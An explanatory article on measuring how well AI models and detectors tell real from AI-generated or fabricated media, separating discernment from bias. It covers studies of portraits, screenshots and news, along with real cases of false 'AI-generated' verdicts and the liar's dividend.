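Under the equal-width assumption, that rate is Φ(d' + z(F)). The next table converts d' into the other measures, with balanced accuracy calculated at c = 0.

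| d' | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Fakes caught at 5% false alarms | Fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 | 99% | 95% |

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which used d' to test whether AI models could recognise individual animals, describes a d' of 2 as "strong". That is fair for many purposes, but an AI judge with a d' of 2 would miss nearly two-thirds of fakes if it were limited to rejecting 1 per cent of genuine items.

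Fixing the false alarm rate requires many genuine items to set the threshold accurately. With 300 genuine items, the threshold for a 1 per cent rate depends on the three or so that look most fake. The same threshold may give a different rate on other material, so the tester should check it on genuine items not used to set it.

A good test report would give the counts in all four cells of the confusion matrix, along with d' and c and their confidence intervals. Readers can calculate balanced accuracy or F1 from the counts. If the judge gives scores, the report should also include the AUC and the detection rate at a false alarm rate that users could accept.

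### The limits of d'

The formula for d' assumes that the evidence for fakes is as spread out as the evidence for genuine items. Fakes from many different generators could easily vary more. If they do, d' changes with the threshold.

Suppose the average fake is 2 standard deviations above the average genuine item, but the fakes are twice as spread out. With a low threshold, the judge might catch 84 per cent of fakes and reject 50 per cent of genuine items, for a d' of 1. With the same evidence but a high threshold, it might catch 50 per cent of fakes and reject 2.3 per cent of genuine items, for a d' of 2.

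This is another reason to be careful about comparing ScamAI and Sightengine, whose thresholds are far apart. A single detector could produce both sets of results at two different thresholds if its scores for altered images were about 1.4 times as spread out as its scores for genuine ones, so the two tools might discern equally well.

The tester can't tell from a single pair of rates whether the spreads are equal. If the judge gives scores, the tester can plot z(H) against z(F) at several thresholds. If the bell-curve model holds, the points form a straight line whose slope is the spread of the genuine items divided by the spread of the fakes, so equal spreads give a slope of 1. If the slope clearly differs from 1, AUC is the better measure of discernment.

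Laubrock tested how well the theory fits language models by telling them that either 20 or 80 per cent of the texts were AI-written, which should change c but not d'. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers varied enough to tell, c shifted reliably in all of them, but d' in only three. The theory is so far a reasonable approximation for these models, though small differences in d' between prompts may mean little.

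The same experiments show that c depends on both the model and the prompt. Changing which answer the prompt named first moved c by 0.78 on average, more than twice the distance between Judge C's threshold and neutral. A tester who reports that a chatbot "leans toward fake" should also give the question's wording.

Both measures also depend on the test items, so it makes little sense to quote a detector's d' or AUC without naming the test. In Laubrock's tests, the base version of the model Gemma 3 12B had a d' of 1.64 on textbook summaries and −0.36 on short chat messages. Gushchin and colleagues report that the image detector RINE had an AUC of 0.97 on an older benchmark and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, on difficult images altered by compression, blurring and other processing.

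Pooling results from different kinds of item can produce a score that is wrong for all of them. Suppose a judge has a d' of 2 on both night and daytime photographs, but a c of −1 at night and +1 by day. If the tester pools equal numbers of each, d' falls to 1.3 and c is 0. The judge then appears less discerning than it is. It also appears unbiased, even though it rejects half of the genuine night photographs. Separate results for each kind of item would show this.

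Finally, a c of 0 is only a neutral point. It doesn't mean that the threshold suits the judge's use.

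## How current AI models score on both measures

The most detailed measurements of discernment and bias in recent chatbots come from the portrait study by Kim and colleagues. In June and July 2026, they gave 19 vision-language models, which take pictures and text, a test that 1,667 adults had already taken. The best models distinguished real faces from AI ones better than people did. But many of the models strongly favored one answer, while people on average did not.

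### The portrait test

The real portraits were photographs from a public collection of faces. ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 described each photograph and then made a new portrait from the description. Each adult practised on four portraits with feedback and then judged 20 more, half of them real. The models saw four portraits with the correct answers and then judged 66 real and 132 AI portraits, each in a separate request. They answered "real" or "AI" and gave a confidence rating and a one-sentence reason.

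The table lists nine of the 19 models by detection rate. Where the paper's text doesn't give d' or c, the values are calculated from its percentages, using the same correction for extreme rates.

| Model | AI portraits caught | Real photos called AI | d' | c | Place by d' among the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 3.41 | −0.97 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 | 7 |
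| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.2% | 16.7% | 2.22 | −0.16 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.4% | 12.1% | 2.23 | +0.03 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 16.7% | 2.00 | −0.05 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.8% | 4.5% | 2.42 | +0.42 | 3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 40.9% | 12.1% | 0.91 | +0.68 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 | 8 |

Opus 4.8 misidentified 45 of the 66 real photographs as AI-generated, accepting only 31.8 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol made that mistake once. A test made only of AI portraits would leave out these errors and put Opus 4.8 in second place, ahead of Sol.

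Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick are at opposite ends of the detection ranking, but they discern about equally well and differ mostly in their thresholds. If the bell-curve model holds, raising Opus's threshold until it rejected as few real photos as Llama did would leave it catching only about a fifth of the AI portraits, roughly the same share that Llama caught.

Unlike Opus 4.8, whose evidence was weak, Fable 5 had the highest d' in the study, but its threshold was so low that it called nearly a quarter of the real photographs AI. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 88.6 per cent, almost the same as the 88.5 per cent scored by people in their twenties, whose d' was only 2.33. With a neutral threshold, a judge with Fable 5's d' would catch about 96 per cent of the AI portraits and reject about 4 per cent of the real ones.

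That estimate is rough because Fable 5 caught every fake, so its d' depends on the correction for perfect scores. Its 95 per cent interval, 3.10 to 3.75, is also too narrow. Kim and colleagues calculated it by resampling the portraits, but Fable 5's detection rate is perfect in every resample and so never varies. Sol's interval is 2.65 to 3.75, so the study can't establish which of the two discerns better.

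### How people compared

The adults caught 84.7 per cent of the AI portraits and accepted 85.7 per cent of the real ones. Discernment was much lower in older age groups, with an average d' of 2.33 for people in their twenties, 1.76 for people in their forties and 0.87 for people in their sixties. The average c was close to 0 in every age group.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models now have better discernment than young adults but lack people's balance between suspicion and trust. The first claim is well supported for these portraits, but the second compares single models with averages of many people. If half the people in an age group were very suspicious and the other half very trusting, their average c would still be about 0. The result therefore shows that people had no shared leaning, but it doesn't show that a typical person had none.

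People's answers may also have been balanced because the test itself was balanced. Half of the practice portraits were AI-made and half were real, which gave people a reason to expect an even mix. Kim and colleagues cite other studies in which people tended to accept AI-made media as authentic.

### Verdicts, confidence and reasons

Kim and colleagues ran the whole test five more times, each time with a different set of four labelled examples. The average model changed its verdict at least once over the six runs on about one image in four. Fable 5 changed its verdict on the fewest images, 11.4 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 36.7 per cent.

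Not all of this was due to the examples, because some models also give different answers to an identical prompt. Kim and colleagues repeated the original test on four of the June models 15 days later. Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5 per cent of its verdicts when the prompt was the same and an average of 6.8 per cent when the examples were different, so the examples clearly mattered. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 9.1 and 11.4 per cent, so most of its changes would probably have happened anyway.

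The choice of examples could make a model look much better or worse. GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy ranged from 64 to 82 per cent over the five new sets. Sol averaged 92.1 per cent but fell to 84.5 per cent with one set. Two weaker models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 Flash, changed their verdicts on about 30 per cent of images, but the changes cancelled out and their scores stayed nearly constant. A model with a stable score may therefore still give different answers to a user who asks about the same image twice.

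Confidence ratings were more useful in the newer models. Llama 4 Maverick's average confidence was 87.5 out of 100, but its balanced accuracy was 58.3 per cent. Most of the June models were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their ratings were nearly useless for identifying doubtful verdicts. Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, and it was 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong. Fable 5's gap was 9.3 points. Both gaps are improvements but still modest on a 100-point scale.

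The models' reasons were a poor guide to whether their verdicts were correct. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini sort 3,738 reasons by the type of evidence they cited, without telling it the correct answers. About half cited skin or surfaces that looked too smooth. Verdicts with this reason were 24 points more accurate than average on AI portraits but 78 points less accurate on real photographs. Verdicts that called a picture "natural" showed the reverse pattern.

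Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that has answered "AI" will tend to mention something that sounds artificial. A fairer test is to compare only "AI" verdicts. Those that mentioned smoothness were right 12 points more often than those that didn't, so the reason did carry some information. But this comparison pools all 19 models, and the more accurate ones may have mentioned smoothness more often.

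The models almost never said that they were guessing. Among the people, 49 per cent reported relying on a feeling or intuition.

### How far the portrait results apply

The portraits are a narrow test because they show single faces and the researchers made the AI versions in July 2025. A model that catches all of them may miss fakes from newer generators. ChatGPT-4o's portraits were harder than Imagen 3's for people and for 15 of the 19 models, which suggests another generator could change the scores considerably. The weighting also assumes equal numbers of real and AI images, which is unlikely to match what users upload.

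The models may have had an unfair advantage because some of the images could have been in their training data. The real photographs were already public, and the AI versions had been online since August 2025. The human participants were volunteers recruited online, mostly in their twenties and thirties and mostly using phones.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also replaced their leading models, Anthropic with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI with GPT-6.2. The scores in the table may not carry over to these models, since Opus 4.8 leaned far more toward "AI" than Sonnet 4.6, an earlier and cheaper model from the same company.

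### Screenshots and documents

Several leading models show the opposite tendency on images that contain a lot of text. For *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 real screenshots, news pages and photographed documents in 28 languages, and generated 10,000 fakes with a similar mix of topics and formats. They removed the metadata and saved every image as a JPEG so that detectors couldn't use file format as a shortcut.

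| Model | Fakes caught | Real images called fake | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.1% | 6.6% | 1.63 | +0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 1.2% | 2.28 | +1.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 2.6% | 1.63 | +1.13 |

The d' and c values are calculated from the two rates. Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same d' in the portrait study, at 2.22, but its c was −0.16 there and +1.12 here. It leaned slightly toward "AI" on portraits but strongly toward "real" here, where it caught about half of the fakes instead of nine in ten.

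GPT-5.4 leaned toward answering "real" in both studies. On the portraits, it correctly identified real photographs 39 percentage points more often than AI-generated images.

The two studies used different images, but Kim and colleagues also gave the models four labelled examples while Zhang and colleagues gave none, which could account for part of Sonnet 4.6's shift. Either way, a tester can describe a model as "suspicious" or "trusting" only for a particular task and prompt.

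The fakes in the table may also be harder to detect than average. The three detection rates are identical to those Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-Image-2 alone, the hardest of their four generators. The models' overall accuracy was 68 to 78 per cent for that generator and 78 to 95 per cent for the other three, so the models may lean less toward "real" with other fakes. Gemini's figures also warrant some caution because its reported accuracy of 77.9 per cent doesn't match the average of its two rates, 74.3 per cent.

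Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on GPT-Image-2 pictures of ordinary scenes with no text. It caught 93.3 per cent of these, compared with 37.8 per cent of the text-heavy fakes. They attribute the gap to text hiding the signs of AI generation. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only fakes, so GPT-5.4 may have been more likely to answer "fake" for any ordinary scene, real or generated.

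Specialised detectors can shift even more abruptly between favouring "real" and favouring "fake". The detector DFFreq normally labelled 99.6 per cent of real images and 32.5 per cent of fakes correctly. When Zhang and colleagues compressed the same images, it labelled them all real. When they added random visual noise instead, it labelled 99.6 per cent of the fakes and 98.8 per cent of the real images as fake.

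### Chat messages

Some chatbots label text as AI-written just as rarely. Before the experiments on German texts described earlier, Laubrock ran a pilot in which four commercial models judged short chat messages. Students wrote some of the messages, and two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the others. No model labelled more than 16 per cent of the AI messages as AI-written with any of the five prompts he used. Opus 4.6 recognised at most 14 per cent of its own messages as AI-written.

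The AUC calculated from Opus 4.6's confidence ratings was between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. The model could often rank AI messages as more suspicious than human ones, even though it answered "human" to nearly all of them. GPT-5.4 mini's AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34, so it tended to rank human messages as more suspicious. Both models would fail a test that only counted the AI messages they caught, but a different threshold could help only Opus 4.6.

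### Fact-checkers that withhold a verdict

Models that check claims often have a third option besides true and false, such as "not enough evidence". In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) asked five models to label 61,514 claims in 30 languages as true or false, or to give no verdict. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73 per cent of the claims it judged, but it gave no verdict on 43 per cent of the claims, so it got about 42 per cent of the full set right. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was less accurate but gave no verdict on only 10 per cent.

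In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) found the same Llama model to be much more cautious. Without outside evidence, it answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of 500 claims. A version of the system that could look up evidence gave that answer for only 12. This caution seems sensible, because the model had less information.

Withheld verdicts complicate the false alarm rate. Suppose a fact-checker receives 100 true claims, accepts 45, rejects 5 and gives no verdict on 50. Its false alarm rate is 5 per cent of all the true claims, or 10 per cent of those it judged. If readers take "not enough evidence" to mean "probably false", they will doubt 55 of the true claims. A tester should therefore report the share of withheld verdicts separately for true and false claims.

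Bakke and Heggelund also found that Llama refused to argue for claims more often than it refused to argue against them. Their system has the model write imaginary fact-checking articles, then searches for real documents that resemble them. The model refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when told to support them, but for only 2 when told to refute them.

The model's refusals to argue for some claims don't necessarily show biased judgment. One of the claims was that 5G causes COVID-19, and refusing to argue for that is reasonable. The refusal counts don't separate true claims from false ones, so they don't show how often the model refused to support a true one. Asking for supporting articles instead of the system's usual ones also lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts by only 4 percentage points, even though it changed many of the documents that the search found.

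All the models in these two studies are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models withhold verdicts. They are useful mainly as a warning about how to count withheld verdicts.

### Tests with few true claims

Some newer tests of fact-checking still leave out true claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), for example, tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims in the news and found that they repeated the claims more than 28 per cent of the time.

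In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) used 190 claims in each of four languages, none of them labelled true. Accuracy was the share of false claims that a model refuted. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80 per cent in English and 18 per cent in Romanian. It may have understood the Romanian evidence less well or been less willing to answer "refuted" in Romanian. Shah acknowledges that a tendency to answer "refuted" could raise the scores, and concentrates on how they change when the evidence gets worse. But a change in that tendency could also change the scores.

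Full Fact ran a less formal trial from February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, including some that remained after the fact-checks came out.

By a count of Full Fact's list, at least one chatbot accepted something fabricated or fictional as real in 19 of the 39 cases. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defences, and Grok accepted an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances. Many of the other errors put real footage in the wrong place or year.

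Models less often made the opposite error of rejecting something real. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact published its article. Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York.

These results don't show that the chatbots lean toward "real". Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that look false, so the chatbots had far more chances to accept a fake than to reject something genuine. Full Fact also reports the number of errors but not the error rate for each kind of item.

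The companies also had reasonable objections. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used its developer service instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that when Google repeated the test, its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. Full Fact's examples are still good evidence that these errors happen, but they don't measure how well a chatbot judges an uploaded picture.

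### Rejecting real news

Two studies from 2026 counted how often models call real news fake. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models the text of real articles without letting them look anything up. DeepSeek-V3.2 called entertainment stories fake more often than hard news by 10.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 by 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference.

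Style doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap between entertainment and hard news, because rewriting the entertainment stories to sound like hard news had only small and inconsistent effects. In a sample of the errors, the models often treated claims about people's private lives as impossible to verify. A single false alarm rate for "news" would hide this gap. But the gap doesn't show whether the two models have a lower threshold for calling celebrity stories fake or find them harder to judge. To find out, Lai would also need to compare how many fake stories of each kind the models caught.

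False alarm rates are highest on news too recent for a model to know about. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested four models on passages of genuine market news from 2026, mixed with invented articles. Without web search, the models saw one passage at a time and had to say whether it was fabricated.

| Model | Invented articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged | d' | c |
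|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 3.0 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 2.7 | −1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 2.3 | −1.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 2.2 | −0.3 |

Overall, the models flagged 98 per cent of the invented articles and 46 per cent of the genuine passages. The d' and c values, calculated here from Zhang and Stadie's rates, suggest that the models separated the two kinds fairly well, but that three of the four had an extremely low threshold for answering "fabricated". Zhang and Stadie conclude instead that the models can't tell invented articles from real news.

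A second test supports this reading. Zhang and Stadie showed the models five passages at once and told them that exactly one was fabricated. The models picked the right one 94 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A model only has to choose the most suspicious passage, so its threshold for calling a passage fabricated doesn't affect the result.

An AI model wrote all the invented articles, though, so the tested models may have been recognising its style rather than judging whether the events had happened. Their d' might be much lower on fakes by a skilled human writer.

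The models also showed little suspicion unless they were asked whether an article was real. Zhang and Stadie had GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash forecast share prices with one of the invented articles among five passages of news. The models gave the invented event as a reason for their prediction in 95 per cent of these forecasts and questioned whether it was real in only 6 per cent.

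## What it costs to reject genuine evidence

Outside a test, a false alarm gives people a reason to dismiss something real. This happened in March 2026, when the detector Hive rated a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, 96.9 per cent likely to be AI-generated.

### The café video

Netanyahu posted the video to end a rumour that he was dead, which had spread during the second week of the Iran war. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, though some of those posts probably denied the rumour.

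On 12 March the Israeli prime minister gave a press briefing by video, and a blurry still seemed to show six fingers on one hand. Fact-checkers explained that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm, but Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users the finger was "a classic AI artifact" (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*).

Three days later Netanyahu posted the café video, in which he orders coffee, jokes about his death and holds up both hands. IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'* quotes an X post that said a detection app had shown the video to be "96.9% created with AI and is not real". The post was wrong about the video and also misread Hive's score, which was the probability that the video was AI-generated, not the proportion of it made with AI. According to Blachez and colleagues, other users said the result proved that Netanyahu had been killed, which wouldn't have followed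 even if Hive had been right.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that the video is authentic. The café posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero compared the video with footage of the café's interior from September 2025 and found the same beams and shelves. Some sceptics had said that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, but two researchers at Northwestern University found that the date on the screen was in 2026.

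Most of the forensic evidence also suggested that the video was real. GetReal Security, a detection company co-founded by the image forensics expert Hany Farid, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, run by the human rights organisation WITNESS, passed the video to three independent teams. They used tools that examine lip movements, face swaps and motion, and all three concluded that it was very likely authentic. The Northwestern researchers' analysis of Netanyahu's videos gave mixed results. The café's photographs and the matching interior are therefore especially useful, because they don't depend on detection software.

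Hive's error may have come from the blurred background. Blachez and colleagues suspected a filter or light edit, while the teams that WITNESS consulted thought the phone had probably recorded in portrait mode. Hive did not answer Blachez and colleagues' questions, so the cause is unconfirmed.

Nobody has measured how many people the score persuaded. The rumour was older than the video, Grok also called the video a deepfake, and viewers had found other "clues", such as coffee that didn't move in the cup. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates such claims, told Chowdhury that people who lost one argument moved on to the next piece of supposed evidence. Some of those who cited Hive had probably made up their minds already.

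Netanyahu could keep producing evidence. On 16 March he posted an outdoor video, which users of X's Community Notes labelled fake because his ring seemed to vanish. On 17 March he posted another with the US ambassador. A person who films an air strike on a phone usually has only one recording and no prominent official to back it up.

### A photograph from October 2023

In an earlier case, Israel's government posted a picture after the Hamas attack of October 2023 that it said showed the burnt body of a baby. DW's *Fact check* reports that the influencer Jackson Hinkle claimed AI had made the picture and attached a screenshot from the detector AI or Not as proof. One post with such a screenshot had more than 21 million views before it came down, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

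Farid told 404 Media that the picture showed no signs of AI. AI or Not later changed its finding to "inconclusive", explaining that the image was compressed and that someone had altered it to hide identifying details. The company also said it had refined its detector. Farid assessed only how the picture was made, which could not establish who the victim was or how the child had died.

At least one record of the case does not reflect the company's correction. OECD's *AI-Generated Image Shared as War Propaganda in Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the picture as AI-generated and "confirmed as fake by detection tools". The entry's summary, which is itself labeled "AI generated", repeats the detection error in a database where researchers might look for reliable examples.

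People can make the same mistake without a detector. In the same month, Poynter (2023) reported that a Community Note had wrongly labeled a graphic image from the war as AI-generated. Most of the misleading war footage fact-checkers found at the time was real footage from another place or year.

Human rights groups now do extra work because they expect people to challenge real footage. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, told Chowdhury that groups use its response force to confirm that footage is real before anyone disputes it. That takes time and specialists even when the footage is genuine and nobody questions it.

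### The liar's dividend

Someone who wants to escape blame can exploit doubt about genuine evidence. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage "the liar's dividend" in a 2019 paper on deepfakes. They argued that as people learn how convincing fakes can be, a guilty person's claim that a real recording is fake becomes easier to believe. Warning the public about deepfakes therefore also helps liars.

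Dismissing a genuine recording as AI-generated doesn't always work. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two others making embarrassing remarks about politics, but the recording was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and found that 91.4 per cent distrusted it and 1.9 per cent believed it. The most common reason commenters gave for their distrust was that AI could not yet imitate such a conversation, with its overlapping voices, local jargon and inside jokes. Others pointed to Ardol's reputation.

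Mohamed also examined reactions to an actual deepfake, a voice recording in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Of the comments, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust, but only about a tenth of the reasons concerned AI. More often, people distrusted the Israeli presenter who had shared the recording, and some accepted it as real but defended the orders. The commenters were mostly right both times, but often for reasons that had little to do with the audio. People might have believed Ardol's excuse from a more popular politician, and better voice generators have since weakened the commenters' main argument against it. The most-liked comments may also differ from what most readers thought.

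Experiments give a better estimate of the effect. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five, run between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned about a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by a former politician, then saw a response written by the researchers. In four of the studies, the politician either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

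The table gives the change in support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing.

| How people learned of the scandal | Claim stressing uncertainty | Claim blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four studies combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

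The effects for text are modest but consistent. In the first study, 44 per cent of people who saw no response to the text story said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a false claim. Even supporters of the other party became a little more favourable to the politician.

Three of the four tests found no significant benefit from denying a video. The text stories in those two studies were transcripts of the same videos, so the politicians' words can't explain the difference between video and text. However, the politician responded to a video by saying that someone had made a deepfake, and to a text story by saying only that it was untrue, which may be easier to believe.

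In another of the five studies, politicians who called a story misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised, but did not do significantly better than those who simply denied it. Part of the "dividend" may therefore come from denial itself. A single false claim of misinformation also didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence. The results for belief in the scandal were mixed until the last study, which used a clearer question. In that study, 44 per cent believed the story when the politician said nothing, compared with 35 or 36 per cent after a false claim. In a further experiment, fact-checking removed the politician's gain.

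These experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so the weak results for video may no longer hold. A newer experiment suggests they don't, although it made a different comparison. In Grohmann, Halle and Appel's *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), 182 people in Germany watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, accompanied by an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

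| Average rating out of 7 | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| First politician's leadership ability | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Second politician's leadership ability | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that the first video was manipulated | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that the second video was manipulated | 3.32 | 4.12 |

Politicians who lied about the video were rated 1.22 points higher on leadership than those who apologized for being drunk at work. But nobody in the experiment saw the video without a response, so the gap could be large because the apology, which admits the offence, hurt the politicians rather than because the lie helped them. The belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the difference (0.20 points).

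The ratings of the videos are stronger evidence, since the claim made people more suspicious of genuine footage. For the second politician, it moved the average rating from the "not manipulated" side to roughly the midpoint, which meant "undecided", and that may be enough for a liar.

Neither team showed participants a detector's result. A false "AI-generated" result would probably make such a lie more convincing, but these experiments don't show by how much.

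### Deepfake claims in court

Unlike social media, a court has a judge who can ask for evidence that a recording is fake. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash would not confirm that Elon Musk had made certain recorded remarks about its cars, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The California judge, Evette Pennypacker, objected that this reasoning would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they said on camera.

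US federal courts already require whoever offers a recording to produce enough evidence for a jury to find it authentic. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has considered adding a step for alleged deepfakes, in draft Rule 901(c). The party calling an item an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence of that. If it did, the party offering the item would have to show it was more likely than not authentic. In 2025 the committee kept this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

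The proposal it did publish that year, Rule 707, would hold machine-generated output offered without an expert witness to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. This would presumably apply to a detector's score, so a lawyer could not simply hand the jury a screenshot showing "96.9 per cent".

Draft Rule 901(c) would make an unsupported deepfake claim less useful, but a detector that often flags genuine recordings could provide that support. Whoever offered the genuine recording would then have to pay for experts or find the original file, which is a serious burden for someone without much money. Chowdhury also raises the possibility that war crimes tribunals will struggle with disputed footage, but gives no example of a tribunal rejecting genuine evidence for this reason.

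### Writers accused of using AI

People whose own work is wrongly flagged as AI often have less chance to respond. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes how Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, submitted a writing sample for a job. The prospective client replied that several detectors had flagged it as AI. McGraw said she had written it all herself.

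McGraw believes she lost the job because of the result. The client told NPR that she had screened the sample but chose another writer for experience and fit. Both could be sincere, since a suspicion can affect a decision without being the stated reason. McGraw was paid for the sample, so her possible loss was the larger contract. The report relies on her word that she didn't use AI.

In late 2022 a detector gave 98.7 per cent confidence that a machine had written a passage from science writer Janelle Shane's 2019 book, which came out years before ChatGPT. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, told NPR that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to the model, and that many detectors classify predictable text as AI-written. If Shane's book was in the training data, publishing it led to the false alarm.

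An accusation can also change how someone writes. McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that the inconsistency will look human. She writes under these constraints on every job, whether or not anyone runs a detector.

NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) found school districts from Utah to Alabama spending thousands of dollars on similar tools to check students' work. Mike Perkins, who studies academic integrity, told NPR that the tools were "not fit for purpose" because they both missed AI text and flagged human writing. Some newer detectors do much better on the tests described earlier, but that is little help to a student who can't find out why the software flagged an essay.

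Publishers also have a real problem with AI-generated submissions. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 the number had doubled, and its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily closed submissions because so many AI stories were coming in. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks they could help editors who check the results, and he advises that "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation."

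Sending an ordinary rejection when a detector flags a story would protect the writer's reputation. It would also hide the detector's mistakes, because magazines reject most stories anyway and the writer would have no reason to suspect a detector.

### What missed fakes cost

Missed fakes can do harm faster and on a larger scale. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Arup would have been better off with a judge that caught the fake call, even if it also wrongly doubted a few genuine ones, since an employee can usually check a call by phoning a colleague.

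Courts also receive fake evidence. In September 2025, California judge Victoria Kolakowski threw out a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video of a witness. She noticed the problem herself. If she hadn't, the defendants could have lost because of fabricated testimony.

In wars, fabricated scenes compete with real evidence for attention. WHYY's *Fake babies, real horror* describes AI images of bloodied, abandoned infants in Gaza that people viewed millions of times in 2023. During the Netanyahu rumour, people shared an apparently AI-generated video of him lying injured on rubble, so people who accepted everything as real would also have been misled about whether he was hurt. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) reports that an Israeli-backed campaign had earlier used AI-generated videos to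 encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

Broadcasters can make the damage worse. In Sudan, somebody made an AI recording of a paramilitary leader plotting with civilian politicians, either as satire or to raise awareness. Other people later shared it as authentic, and according to Mohamed, so did national television.

Recognising a fake doesn't always prevent harm. PsyPost reports on experiments in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the week.

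### Comparing the two harms

The table compares typical cases. Individual cases vary, and the entries about remedies are judgments rather than measurements.

| Error | Who bears most of the cost | Can it be reversed? | Can the victim appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real war footage rejected | Victims, witnesses and whoever filmed it | Sometimes, with the original file or other footage | Rarely, unless a fact-checker or rights group takes up the case |
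| Human writing called AI | The writer | Drafts may clear the writer's name, but the job may be gone | Only if they learn of the verdict and someone will listen |
| Real recording excluded from a trial | The party relying on it | Possibly, if a higher court orders a new trial | Yes, but it is slow and expensive |
| Fake war scene accepted | The people it misleads or falsely accuses | Partly, because corrections miss some viewers | They can publish a denial, which people may not believe |
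| Fake caller accepted | Whoever sends the money | Only if a bank stops or recovers the payment | They can report the fraud, often too late |
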